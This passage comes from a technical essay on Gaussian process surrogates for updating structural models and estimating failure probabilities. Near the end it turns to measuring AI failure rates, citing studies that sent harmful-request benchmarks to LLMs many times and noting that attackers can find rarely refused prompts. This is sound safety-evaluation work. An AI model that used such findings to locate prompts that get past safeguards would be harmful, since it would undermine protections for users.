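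Li and colleagues also approximate the log-likelihood, but their reason is that a Gaussian process fitted to the likelihood itself can predict negative values, which a likelihood can never take. Exponentiating a predicted log-likelihood always gives a positive number.

Surrogates for the log-likelihood can fail when the size of the measurement error is unknown. Martínez Colán tried to infer three error parameters together with two physical ones. With the physical parameters fixed, changing the error parameters moved the log probability from about −2,400 to −4.3 million. On eight test points, every predicted log probability was within 10% of the true value, but the surrogate ranked the most probable point seventh. It predicted −5,290 for that point, and the true value was −5,028. This 5% error matters because the sampler uses differences between log probabilities, and a difference of 262 changes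 the probability by a factor of $e^{262}$. The calculation had not converged when it ended.

A response surrogate avoids this problem because a structure's frequencies do not depend on how accurately someone measures them. Valdebenito and colleagues inferred the noise level along with three stiffnesses, and their noise estimate was 0.0584, compared with 0.0582 from direct calculation. A response surrogate is therefore usually the better choice for a vibration test with a dozen frequencies. A log-likelihood surrogate makes more sense when there are thousands of correlated readings and the engineer can fix the error sizes in advance.

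### Building the surrogate

The first runs should cover the whole range of plausible parameter values. A common scheme is the Latin hypercube. To place 20 runs, the engineer divides each parameter's range into 20 equal slices and arranges the runs so that every slice contains exactly one. Martínez Colán began with 20 such runs for two parameters, and Valdebenito and colleagues began with ten runs for three parameters. Li and colleagues used between four and ten points from a Hammersley sequence, a fixed pattern that also spreads points evenly.

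The engineer then chooses a kernel. All three studies used the squared exponential in at least some of their tests, with a separate length-scale for each input, so that the surrogate can vary quickly with one parameter and slowly with another. The usual way to set the length-scales and the variance is to maximize the probability that the Gaussian process assigns to the $n$ outputs obtained so far:

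$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^{\top}K^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term is higher when the settings fit the outputs well, and the second is higher when the kernel allows the function less freedom. Together they discourage functions that are too stiff to fit the runs or so flexible that they could fit anything. The maximization can end at a local peak, so Martínez Colán repeated it from several starting points.

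A Gaussian process surrogate for a model with $d$ inputs has $d+2$ settings: one length-scale per input, the variance and the constant mean. In the largest problem Li and colleagues tried, the first surrogate had nine settings to estimate from ten runs of the expensive model. Early length-scale estimates are therefore rough, and so are the error bands that depend on them.

Most of the parameter range usually has almost no posterior probability, and accuracy there is of little use. Active learning places further runs where they should improve the estimate most. Li and colleagues choose the parameter values that maximize

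$$s^2(\theta)\left(e^{m(\theta)+s(\theta)} - e^{m(\theta)-s(\theta)}\right)p(\theta)$$

Here $m$ is the predicted log-likelihood, $s$ is its standard deviation and $p$ is the prior density. The score is large only where the surrogate is uncertain and the parameter values are plausible. If two candidates have the same uncertainty and prior density but one has a predicted log-likelihood ten units lower, that candidate's score is about 22,000 times smaller.

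Valdebenito and colleagues apply the same idea to a surrogate for the response. They draw 200,000 candidate points from the prior and score each one by how much the surrogate's uncertainty makes the likelihood vary there. They give less weight to points with negligible likelihood, then run the expensive model at the point with the highest score. An engineer estimating a failure probability would instead favor points near the boundary of failure.

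Active learning starts from a poor surrogate and can waste runs at first. On Bridge 705, the first surrogate greatly overestimated the log probability in corners of the parameter range that had no runs. The algorithm placed some runs there, and their results corrected the surrogate. Choosing runs one at a time also makes poor use of parallel computers. Martínez Colán chose four at a time and set a minimum distance between them, because otherwise they could have been nearly identical.

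The method also needs a stopping rule. Valdebenito and colleagues base theirs on the evidence, the constant that normalizes the posterior. Uncertainty about the response makes the evidence uncertain, so they derive an upper bound on the evidence's relative standard deviation. They stop once this bound is below a tolerance, typically between 1% and 10%, twice in a row. Li and colleagues calculate the evidence with the log-likelihood one standard deviation above its prediction, and again with it one standard deviation below. They stop when the difference between the two results is less than 10% of the estimate in two successive rounds.

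On Bridge 705, the algorithm stopped when the center of each parameter's posterior moved by less than a tenth of its spread in three successive rounds. This rule is easy to interpret, but the posterior can stop moving before it is accurate. The rules based on the evidence measure uncertainty more directly, though they still rely on the Gaussian process's variance, which is too small if the estimated length-scales are too long.

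### Adding the surrogate's variance to the likelihood

A surrogate's prediction is only an estimate of what the finite element model would return. Valdebenito and colleagues build this into the likelihood. Take one response, measured $n$ times with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\bar y$ be the average measurement. The surrogate predicts the response as a normal distribution with mean $\mu(\theta)$ and variance $s^2(\theta)$. The measured average then differs from $\mu(\theta)$ for two independent reasons, measurement noise and surrogate error, and their variances add:

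$$p(D \mid \theta) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/n + s^2(\theta)}}\exp\left(-\frac{\left(\bar y - \mu(\theta)\right)^2}{2\left(\sigma^2/n + s^2(\theta)\right)}\right)$$

Where the surrogate is accurate, $s^2$ goes to zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary likelihood. Where it is uncertain, the likelihood is wider, so a mismatch between prediction and measurement counts less against those parameter values. With several responses, the engineer multiplies together one such factor for each. The formula is exact given the Gaussian process, so the sampler can use it without extra simulation.

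In the stiffness example, suppose the surrogate predicts the frequency with a standard deviation of 0.04 hertz near the best-fitting stiffness. The measurement error is 0.03 hertz, so the combined error is 0.05 hertz. The table gives the posterior standard deviation of the stiffness in MN/m.

| | Surrogate treated as exact | Surrogate variance included |
|---|---|---|
| One vibration test | 0.07 | 0.12 |
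| Average of 100 tests | 0.007 | 0.09 |

When the engineer leaves out the surrogate's variance, the posterior is too narrow, and it may also be in the wrong place. If the surrogate's predictions are 0.08 hertz too high, the estimated stiffness is 0.19 lower than the finite element model itself would have given. After a single test, that error is 2.7 standard deviations of the narrow posterior, or 1.6 of the wider posterior that includes the surrogate's variance.

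Ignoring the surrogate's error matters more as data accumulate. Averaging 100 tests divides the noise by ten but does not reduce the surrogate's error, so the posterior that ignores this error is now 13 times too narrow. A surrogate that is accurate enough for one test may be far too crude for a long monitoring campaign like the one on the Jindo Bridge.

Valdebenito and colleagues do not run their own example with the variance left out, so their results don't show how much it matters. Martínez Colán's thesis offers some indirect evidence. Before turning to the real bridge, he tested the method on a simulated frame with five unknowns, using a model fast enough for direct sampling. The surrogate-based sampler used predicted log probabilities in place of exact ones, without the variance. For the settlement of one column, direct sampling gave a credible interval from 14.2 to 21.5 millimeters.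 The surrogate, after meeting its stopping rule, gave 13.7 to 18.5 millimeters, which is a third narrower and has the true value of 18 millimeters close to its upper end. The intervals for the other four unknowns were between 4% and 25% narrower. This is the kind of overconfidence that the formula is meant to prevent, but the surrogate's predictions were also somewhat wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing variance.

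With a surrogate for the log-likelihood, the uncertainty is harder to carry into the posterior. If the log-likelihood has a standard deviation of $s = 3$, the likelihood could be about 20 times higher or lower than predicted. Averaging over that uncertainty multiplies the predicted likelihood by $e^{s^2/2}$, or about 90, so poorly explored regions could dominate the posterior. Li and colleagues use the surrogate's variance to choose new runs and to decide when to stop, but compute the final posterior from the mean prediction alone. This is reasonable if the surrogate is accurate wherever the posterior is high, which the stopping rule has to ensure.

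Adding the variance also only partly solves the problem, because Valdebenito and colleagues estimate the length-scales from the runs and then treat them as known. The predicted variance depends strongly on the length-scale, as in the three-run example in the first section, so overestimating the length-scale makes the variance in the likelihood too small.

### How many runs it saves

Valdebenito and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system of three masses and six springs. They treated three of the spring stiffnesses as unknown and generated ten noisy measurements of the three natural frequencies. After the first ten runs, the bound on the evidence's relative standard deviation was about 150%. Nine more runs satisfied the stopping rule. The posterior means were within 1% of those from direct calculation with ten million runs, and the standard deviations of the stiffnesses were within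 2%.

They also tested the method with only six runs. The posterior standard deviations of the stiffnesses were off by 1% to 6% when active learning chose three of the runs, and by 6% to 23% when all six were random draws from the prior. However, the random runs gave a slightly better mean for one of the stiffnesses, and neither version came close to meeting the stopping rule.

The comparison with ten million runs overstates the surrogate's advantage, because random draws from the prior are an inefficient way to compute a posterior. Li and colleagues used the same system of masses and springs, with different priors and data, and compared their surrogate method with transitional Markov chain Monte Carlo and BUS. Both of those took 10,000 runs, while the surrogate method took 23 on average. The counts of 19 and 23 are close even though one team approximated the frequencies and the other the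 log-likelihood, so on a small, smooth problem it may not matter much which quantity is approximated.

| Test | Unknowns | Runs with a surrogate | Runs by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses and springs, Valdebenito and colleagues | 3 | 19 | 10,000,000 |
| Masses and springs, Li and colleagues | 3 | 23 | 10,000 |
| Link of a robotic arm, Li and colleagues | 3 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Turbine blade, Li and colleagues | 7 | 88 | 10,000 |
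| Simulated frame, Martínez Colán | 2 | 34 | 32,000 |
| Simulated frame, Martínez Colán | 5 | 225 | 80,000 |
| Bridge 705, Martínez Colán | 2 | 56 | 340,000 (projected) |

Bridge 705 is the only real structure in the table. The two unknowns were the stiffness of the concrete and the resistance to rotation at the feet of the piers. The 56 runs would take about eight hours, four at a time. Direct sampling would take 16 years on one computer, so nobody has done it. Martínez Colán instead compared the result with that from an earlier surrogate for the bridge's responses, built from a grid of 112 runs. The two estimates of the concrete's stiffness were 27.5 and 27.3 gigapascals. The agreement is good, but neither surrogate's posterior has been checked against one from the finite element model itself.

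The bridge also shows that a surrogate cannot correct errors in the model or the data, because an accurate surrogate reproduces the answer they would have given anyway. The conventional sensors gave a 90% credible interval of 26.4 to 28.6 gigapascals for the concrete, while the optical fiber gave 32.4 to 36.2. At least one of these intervals must be wrong or too narrow, and Martínez Colán suspects one group of conventional sensors.

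Ramancha, Vega and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian model updating with finite element vs surrogate models*, compared the two methods on a large, detailed model of a miter gate, a pair of steel doors that holds back the water in a navigation lock. The unknowns described three kinds of damage: lost contact between the gate and the wall, steel thinned by corrosion, and slack in the diagonal rods that brace the gate. Ramancha and colleagues updated the finite element model directly on parallel computers, then repeated the updating with a Gaussian process and with a polynomial surrogate, and judged the surrogates' posteriors sufficiently accurate.

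The surrogates cut computing time by a factor of about four, which is much less than the savings in the table. One likely reason is that parallel computing had already shortened the direct calculation. Savings in runs and in time can also differ a lot because fitting the surrogate and searching for new points take time. On the simulated frame, the surrogate saved time once a single model run took longer than about 0.02 seconds with two unknowns, or 0.1 seconds with five. Nearly all realistic finite element models are slower than that. At 65 seconds a run, 225 runs of the masonry tower model would take about four hours, compared with 15 days for 20,000 runs.

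### More inputs, more runs

A grid is the simplest way to cover a parameter range, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The grid for Bridge 705 used 112 runs for two inputs. At the same spacing, five inputs would take about 133,000 runs, and seven would take about 15 million.

A Gaussian process can use far fewer points than a grid, but the number it needs still depends on the number of inputs. With a squared exponential kernel, each run is informative about inputs within roughly a length-scale of it. Suppose the nearest run differs from the point of interest by half a length-scale in every input. The table shows the correlation between the function's values at the two points, and how much of the original variance remains after that run.

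| Inputs | Correlation | Variance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 71% |
| 7 | 0.42 | 83% |
| 12 | 0.22 | 95% |

With 12 inputs, as in the larger Jindo Bridge model, a run that is fairly close to the point of interest in every parameter provides almost no information about the output there. The surrogate needs many more runs to reach the same accuracy as with fewer inputs, and if the number of runs is fixed, its error bands stay wide.

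For the simulated frame, the number of runs grew from 34 to 225 when the team went from two unknowns to five at the same stopping tolerance, although they also added sensors. At a stricter tolerance, the version with five unknowns had not converged after 515 runs.

Fitting an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes each fit eight times slower, and a few thousand runs is about the practical limit. Finding the best next run also gets harder as inputs are added, because random candidates are sparser in a larger space. Li and colleagues warn that computational effort and error both tend to increase significantly for likelihoods that are highly nonlinear or not smooth, particularly with many inputs.

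The number of runs needed depends on how many inputs affect the result, which can be much smaller than the number listed. The data appreciably narrowed only two of the turbine blade's seven unknowns, so 88 runs is not as few as it seems. The posterior standard deviation was 64% of the prior's for the thermal expansion coefficient, 82% for the reference temperature, and at least 99% for the other five. When an input barely affects the result, the Gaussian process can give it a long length-scale, so the runs need not be spread finely across it.

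Similarly, the robotic arm needed only ten runs because its posterior was almost as wide as its prior, so there was no narrow peak to find. In the mass and spring system, the data cut the uncertainty about each stiffness to between a third and a sixth of its prior value, and the surrogate needed more than twice as many runs for the same number of unknowns. These examples are therefore weak evidence about problems with seven or more parameters that the data determine well. A sensitivity analysis that reduces the number of parameters beforehand helps the surrogate as much as it helps the updating.

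### Smooth, repeatable and open to checking

The response also has to be smooth. Natural frequencies usually change gradually with stiffness, which suits the squared exponential kernel. But a structure that cracks or loses contact with its support can respond abruptly, and a smooth surrogate then rounds off the jump and may give a narrow error band around the wrong value. Even frequencies can have kinks if two modes swap order as a parameter changes, because the third-lowest frequency, for example, then belongs to a different kind of motion. Engineers can avoid this by matching the modes by shape before fitting the surrogate.

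The examples so far also rely on a finite element model giving the same response each time it is run at a given point, so one run per point is enough. A language model's outputs vary between runs, so a Gaussian process fitted to them needs repeated runs and a noise term.

Finally, the engineer can check the surrogate by running the true model at draws from the surrogate's posterior, where accuracy matters most. A few dozen draws are enough for a useful test. If far more than 5% of the model's responses fall outside the surrogate's 95% error bands, the surrogate's variance is too small, and the engineer can add the same runs to the training data for its next version. For Bridge 705, 24 such runs would take ten hours one after another. Draws from this posterior could not reveal a second peak that the surrogate had missed, so some of the checks should cover the rest of the prior's range.

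## From an updated model to a probability of failure

To turn a posterior over a structure's stiffness into a failure probability, the engineer still has to define failure, choose a distribution for future loads and calculate how likely the structure is to fail under them.

### The limit state and the failure integral

Take again the 10,000-kilogram mass on a spring of unknown stiffness $k$, and suppose it fails when a sideways load $F$ deflects it by more than 30 millimeters. One kilonewton moves a spring of one meganewton per meter by one millimeter, so in these units the deflection is $F/k$. The limit state function is

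$$g(k, F) = 30k - F$$

The first term is the load that the structure can take and the second is the load it receives. In general, let $x$ stand for all the uncertain inputs and $f(x)$ for their joint probability density. The failure probability is then

$$P_F = \int_{g(x) \le 0} f(x)\,dx$$

The integral adds up the probability of every combination of inputs for which the structure fails. It rarely has a closed-form solution, because each value of $g$ may require a finite element run and there may be many inputs. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, mention problems with about a thousand inputs. An earthquake, for example, contributes a separate uncertain input at every time step of the ground motion.

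### How the posterior enters

The load is not the only uncertain quantity, since the engineer doesn't know the structure's parameters exactly either. Papadimitriou, Beck and Katafygiotis (2001), in *Updating robust reliability using structural test data*, defined a "robust" reliability that includes both kinds of uncertainty. Reliability here is one minus the failure probability. The engineer works out the failure probability for each value of the parameters $\theta$ and averages over the posterior:

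$$P(F \mid D) = \int P(F \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

Replacing the posterior with the prior gives the failure probability before the test. To compute either probability, the engineer can treat the parameters as extra random inputs, as Beck and Zuev do, and draw them together with the loads. Papadimitriou and colleagues applied the method to a simple beam model of a single-span bridge and found that updating could change the reliability significantly. In *Updating Robust Reliability using Markov Chain Simulation*, Beck and Au (2000) updated a structure's reliability from its natural frequencies. The spring example does the same with one frequency.

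Suppose the load is normal with a mean of 60 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 12. Before the vibration test, the stiffness has a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Both quantities are normal and independent, so $g$ is normal too, with mean and standard deviation

$$30 \times 4.0 - 60 = 60, \qquad \sqrt{(30 \times 0.8)^2 + 12^2} \approx 26.8$$

Failure begins at $g = 0$, which is 2.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the failure probability is about 1.3 in 100. After the test, the stiffness is 3.56 ± 0.07. The mean of $g$ falls to 46.8 and its standard deviation to 12.2. Zero is now 3.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the failure probability is about 6 in 100,000.

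One frequency measurement has therefore cut the estimate by a factor of about 200, although the structure turned out to be softer than the drawings suggested. The estimate fell because the measurement nearly rules out stiffnesses below 3.0, which had a prior probability of only 11% but accounted for 98% of the original failure probability.

For an engineer who had trusted the drawings completely, the same test would have raised the failure probability from 3 in 10 million, with the stiffness fixed at 4.0, to 5 in 100,000, with it fixed at 3.56. Even if more vibration tests confirmed the estimate of 3.56 and removed all remaining doubt about the stiffness, the failure probability would only fall from 6 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. But if the mass is uncertain by 5%, the stiffness is less certain and the failure probability is about 2 in 10,000.

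### Subset simulation

A realistic model has no such shortcut, and counting failures at 6 in 100,000 would take about 1.6 million runs for a 10% error. Au and Beck proposed subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). It splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ be nested regions, each inside the one before, with the failure region last. Then

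$$P_F = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \dots \times P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

In the spring example, each region is the set of stiffness-load pairs that cause more than a certain deflection. The engineer draws 1,000 pairs, taking the stiffnesses from the posterior and the loads from the load distribution, then computes the deflections and sorts them. The largest 100 will exceed about 21.2 millimeters, so that becomes the first threshold, and the probability of exceeding it is one in ten.

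Each of those 100 pairs then starts a short Markov chain that may not leave the region above the threshold. Ten states per chain, including the starting point, give 1,000 samples from inside the region. The top tenth of these sets the next threshold, and the cycle repeats. The thresholds come out at about 21.2, 24.8, 27.4 and 29.6 millimeters. A little over 60% of the samples beyond the last threshold also exceed 30 millimeters, so the estimate is

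$$0.1^4 \times 0.6 = 6 \text{ in } 100{,}000$$

This takes 4,600 runs: 1,000 at the start and 900 new ones for each threshold. If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 19%, and plain counting would need more than 400,000 runs to match it. The actual error is larger because successive states of a chain resemble each other. Zuev and colleagues show that keeping any fraction of the samples between 0.1 and 0.3 at each stage is about equally efficient. They also show how to use the samples to get a posterior distribution for the failure probability instead of a single estimate.

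Ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo works badly with a thousand inputs, because the chain hardly moves. Au and Beck's version proposes a change to each input separately, accepts or rejects it according to that input's own density, and then runs the model once to check that the output for the new combination is still above the threshold. If the output is not above it, the chain stays where it was. The starting points already follow the right distribution, so no early samples need to be discarded.

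The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but it assumes that moving toward inputs with larger responses leads to failure. If the inputs around a separate failure region produce small responses, the method can discard all the samples there at an early threshold. *Subset sampling method*, a page in the manual for the OpenTURNS software library, says that in some counterexamples the estimate does not converge to the true failure probability. It recommends using any physical insight into the system to avoid large errors.

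### AK-MCS

Even 4,600 runs would take three and a half days with the masonry tower model. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, combined Monte Carlo simulation with a Gaussian process surrogate. The letters stand for active learning, Kriging (another name for Gaussian process regression) and Monte Carlo simulation. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a large population of inputs, often a million, from their distribution, without running the model on them.
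2. Run the model at a dozen or so inputs and fit a Gaussian process to the resulting values of $g$.
3. Use the Gaussian process to predict $g$ for the whole population, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each member.
4. Calculate $U(x) = |\mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$ for each member, run the model where $U$ is lowest and refit the Gaussian process.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the lowest $U$ in the population is at least 2. The estimated failure probability is the share of the population with a predicted mean of zero or less.

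The score $U$ measures how many standard deviations separate the prediction from the failure boundary. If the Gaussian process is right, the chance that a point lies on the other side of the boundary from its prediction is $\Phi(-U)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $U = 2$ that chance is 2.3%.

Suppose three candidates have predicted margins of 3 ± 1, 40 ± 15 and 10 ± 12 kilonewtons. The first is closest to the boundary and the second has the largest uncertainty, but their scores are 3.0 and 2.7, so both are almost certainly safe. The third has a score of 0.83 and a 20% chance of being a failure, so the engineer runs the model there. The engineer doesn't run it at a point deep in the safe region, even if the predicted margin there is very uncertain, because the estimate depends only on the sign of $g$.

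An estimate made with the surrogate still has the sampling error of the Monte Carlo population. At a failure probability of 6 in 100,000, a population of a million contains about 60 failures, so the relative error is 13%. A population of ten million would reduce this to 4%, and the extra members would require only surrogate predictions. For much smaller probabilities (about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$), *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* replaces the plain Monte Carlo population with another sampling scheme.

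### Accurate on average, wrong about failure

In the spring example, a surrogate that labeled every combination of stiffness and load as safe would be right 99.994% of the time, but its estimate of the failure probability would be zero. Surrogates often start out this way. In *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025), the estimate stayed at zero until the surrogate had 65 runs in a problem with 10 random variables, and 245 runs in one with 30. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning* (Moran and Morato, 2026) compared 11 rules for choosing runs. On a problem with 40 inputs and a true failure probability of about 2 in 1,000, the error remained close to 100% under every rule for the first 75 chosen runs.

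Small errors also matter near the boundary. A surrogate that underestimates large deflections by 3% puts the boundary at a true deflection of 30.9 millimeters instead of 30. The estimated failure probability is then 2 in 100,000, a third of the correct value. The same 3% error would be acceptable for predicting an ordinary deflection of 17 millimeters.

AK-MCS concentrates its runs near the boundary for this reason, but it uses the surrogate's own standard deviation to find the boundary and to decide when to stop. *AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) points out that this standard deviation depends on the Gaussian process's assumptions and estimated settings, and gives no guarantee about the true error. Moran and Morato found an example of this problem on a standard test function with four failure branches. The $U$ rule usually failed to get within 0.1% of the true failure probability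 in 200 runs, a very strict target, even though the surrogate's uncertainty estimate was low. On another test, a pair of connected oscillators, the $U$ rule was among the best.

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured what happens when the surrogate misses a failure region altogether. The benchmark had 11 problems with 2 to 100 inputs. The methods used the same kind of Gaussian process and the same stopping rule, and differed only in how they searched for the next run. Some problems were series systems, which fail if any component fails and so can have several separate failure regions. Yeh counted a region as learned if the surrogate's estimate of its probability was within a factor of two of the true value.

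On three series systems, a gradient-based search left at least one failure region unlearned in 59 of 60 runs of the whole procedure. Across all methods, this happened in 198 runs, and every one underestimated the failure probability. Underestimation is expected here because the surrogate classifies an unlearned failure region as safe.

In 181 of the 198 cases, the procedure used up its budget without meeting the stopping rule, which would have warned an engineer. In the other 17, it stopped normally with an estimate between 38% and 89% of the true value. The rule requires the expected number of misclassified points to be at most 2% of the predicted failures, so the surrogate's estimate of its error was far too low. Thirteen of these 17 runs had chosen their points from a fixed population, as AK-MCS does. Yeh still recommends that approach as the default, together with a check that the runs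 cover the input space. The analysis of missed regions was exploratory and the test problems were formulas and simple trusses, but the mechanism does not depend on the details of either.

One remedy is to use the surrogate only to decide where to run the true model. The engineer samples more heavily where the surrogate predicts failure, counts failures of the true model and reweights them to correct for the uneven sampling. A poor surrogate then makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the sampling can reach every failure region. A limited number of runs can still miss a region. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) therefore keeps drawing some samples from the original input distribution, so that the runs eventually cover all of it.

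Jaber and colleagues instead widen the surrogate's error bands according to how badly it predicts each run when fitted to the others. This gives upper and lower bounds on the failure probability without assuming normally distributed errors. The method assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That is hard to reconcile with choosing each run in response to the previous ones.

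A surrogate may not save any runs if the engineer doesn't know how widely to explore. *Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability* (Speers, Jonathan and Tawn, 2025) compares a Gaussian process method with a sampling method on offshore columns that can resonate with the waves. The Gaussian process method needed less computation when the researchers already knew the right balance between exploring and refining, but sampling was more reliable when they didn't.

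### The load tail

The failure probability of 6 in 100,000 in the spring example has no surrogate error, because the limit state function is a simple formula. But it still depends heavily on the assumed shape of the load distribution, which the vibration test did not check. The table gives the result for two other load distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. The lognormal and the Gumbel, which engineers often use for yearly maximum loads, both give more probability to very large loads.

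| Load distribution | Failure probability before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3 in 100 | 6 in 100,000 |
| Lognormal | 1.4 in 100 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Gumbel | 1.5 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |

Before the test, the choice of load distribution hardly mattered. The combination most likely to cause failure was a stiffness of about 2.4 and a load of 72 kilonewtons, only one standard deviation above the mean, and all three distributions give similar probabilities to such loads. After the test, the stiffness is almost certainly near 3.5, and failure takes a load of about 105 kilonewtons. That is nearly four standard deviations above the mean, which is extremely rare under the normal distribution. Failure is about 60 times more likely under the Gumbel distribution than under the normal, and this difference could easily decide whether the structure meets a building code's target.

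Load records may not show which distribution is correct. If $F$ is the largest load in a year and the Gumbel is correct, there is still an 83% chance that 50 years of records contain no load big enough to cause failure. The distribution of the smaller loads gives some evidence, but the engineer has to extrapolate from it to the loads that would cause failure. Speers and colleagues also treat the structure and its loads separately. They calculate how an offshore structure responds to given sea conditions, and assume that the distribution of those conditions is known or can be estimated with extreme value statistics.

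The calculation also extrapolates the mechanics, from the very small movements in a vibration test to the 30-millimeter deflection that counts as failure. If the spring were 10% softer at large deflections, the failure probability with a normal load would rise from 6 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 1,000.

Nobody has seen this structure fail or come close to failing. The vibration test narrowed the uncertainty in one parameter, the stiffness. The small probability of failure also depends on an equation that converts stiffness into deflection at loads nobody applied, and on an assumed distribution of how often such loads occur. Both may be well founded, since engineers have long tested springs, beams and columns to failure and can use those results for a new structure. But repeating the vibration test, however carefully, would not reveal an error in either.

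### Proof loading

Engineers can test a structure's strength directly with a proof load. They place a known load on it, usually heavier than its normal load, and check that it holds without damage. The truck tests in Virginia and Amsterdam instead measured small deformations to calibrate a model. Surviving a proof load shows that the structure can carry that load, whether or not the model is right.

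Suppose the owner of the spring structure is also worried about collapse. The collapse strength is uncertain, with a mean of 120 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 24, and is unrelated to the stiffness. With a normal load, the probability of collapse is again 1.3 in 100. The vibration test doesn't change this probability, because strength doesn't appear in the frequency equation.

If the structure survives a proof load of 90 kilonewtons, its strength must be above 90. The likelihood is therefore zero for every lower strength and one for every higher strength, so the posterior is the prior with its lower end cut off.

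| Proof load survived (kN) | Chance of collapse during the test | Later collapse probability, normal load | Later collapse probability, Gumbel load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.3 in 100 | 1.5 in 100 |
| 72 | 2.3% | 3.7 in 1,000 | 7 in 1,000 |
| 90 | 11% | 2.4 in 10,000 | 2.6 in 1,000 |

A heavier proof load is more informative but also more likely to destroy the structure. At 90 kilonewtons, the chance of a collapse during the test is about one in nine. In practice, engineers increase the load in steps and watch the deformations so they can stop at the first sign of damage.

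The proof load also does not check the load distribution, so the two columns on the right still differ by a factor of about ten after a 90-kilonewton test. The result applies to the kind of load the engineers applied and to the structure's condition that day. A bridge that held heavy trucks at midspan may still be weak against an earthquake, and corrosion can later reduce the strength the test demonstrated.

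## Stating an AI failure rate and updating it from run counts

The evaluator of an AI system, like the engineer, has to define failure and the conditions of use before estimating the probability of failure. The evaluator also has to specify how the system generates its outputs and who or what judges them.

### What the rate refers to

An AI failure rate is the probability that one unit of use, drawn from a stated input distribution and run with stated settings, meets a stated definition of failure. Changing the unit, the distribution, the settings or the definition can change the rate a great deal.

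Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B 25 times on each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They scored every response with a yes-or-no safety label and with the benchmark's own rubric. When the model had a short safety instruction, 6 requests produced at least one failure by the safety label and 16 by the rubric. Without the instruction, the counts were 57 by the label and 50 by the rubric. The instruction is part of the system under test, so a failure rate measured without it does not apply to the system that includes it.

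A failure rate can be stated per query, step, conversation or task. If an agent makes a serious mistake on one step in 1,000, independently each time, it makes at least one on 4.9% of tasks with 50 steps. A reader who confuses the per-step rate with the per-task rate will be wrong by a factor of 49.

The input distribution matters just as much. Suppose 1% of users' requests are risky, and the model fails on 5% of those and on 1 in 10,000 of the rest. The overall failure rate is then about 6 in 10,000. A test set in which half the requests are risky would give 2.5%, about 40 times higher, even if every output were labeled correctly.

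Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of a response. Broadwater and Broadwater used a temperature of 0.2 and a limit of 768 tokens, and left other settings at the provider's defaults. They did not record the exact model version the provider was serving, which makes their rates hard to reproduce. An evaluator who plans to compare next year's rate with this year's should record both the settings and the model version.

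### The average and the prompts behind it

Let $w(x)$ be the share of use that consists of request $x$, and $p(x)$ the per-query failure probability, the chance that one run of $x$ fails. The failure rate is the average

$$R = \sum_x w(x)\,p(x)$$

This is the evaluator's version of the failure integral. In the engineer's version, $p(x)$ is always 0 or 1, because a given combination of loads and strengths either causes failure or doesn't. For a language model, $p(x)$ can also lie between 0 and 1, and an evaluator can know its average well while knowing little about its individual values.

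For example, in their main experiment, Broadwater and Broadwater sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of risky requests, to Qwen and Gemma 3n E4B. They ran each prompt five times, then 150 times in a separate experiment.

| | Qwen, 5 runs | Qwen, 150 runs | Gemma, 5 runs | Gemma, 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that failed | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

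Five runs of every prompt already gave 28,470 responses per model, so more runs were unlikely to change the average much. But a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of producing no failures in five runs, and only a 5% chance of producing none in 150. The longer experiment therefore found many failing prompts that the shorter one had missed, without changing Qwen's estimated overall failure rate.

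The counts also show that the failures are spread unevenly across prompts. In the longer experiment, 73% of the prompts never failed, and the others failed 28% of the time on average. If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, about 1,840 of the 5,694 prompts would have failed at least once in five runs, and nearly all would have failed at least once in 150.

The average failure rate is the right quantity for predicting how many failures a service will produce, but it can mislead when someone can choose the prompt and try again. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 harmful prompts, and it almost always refused most of them. Yet they estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that prompt would succeed on almost every attempt.

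### Judge error

Judges make two kinds of mistake. Their sensitivity, $Se$, is the probability that they flag a real failure, and their specificity, $Sp$, is the probability that they pass an acceptable output. If the true failure rate is $R$, the judge flags a share $q$ of outputs:

$$q = Se\,R + (1 - Sp)(1 - R)$$

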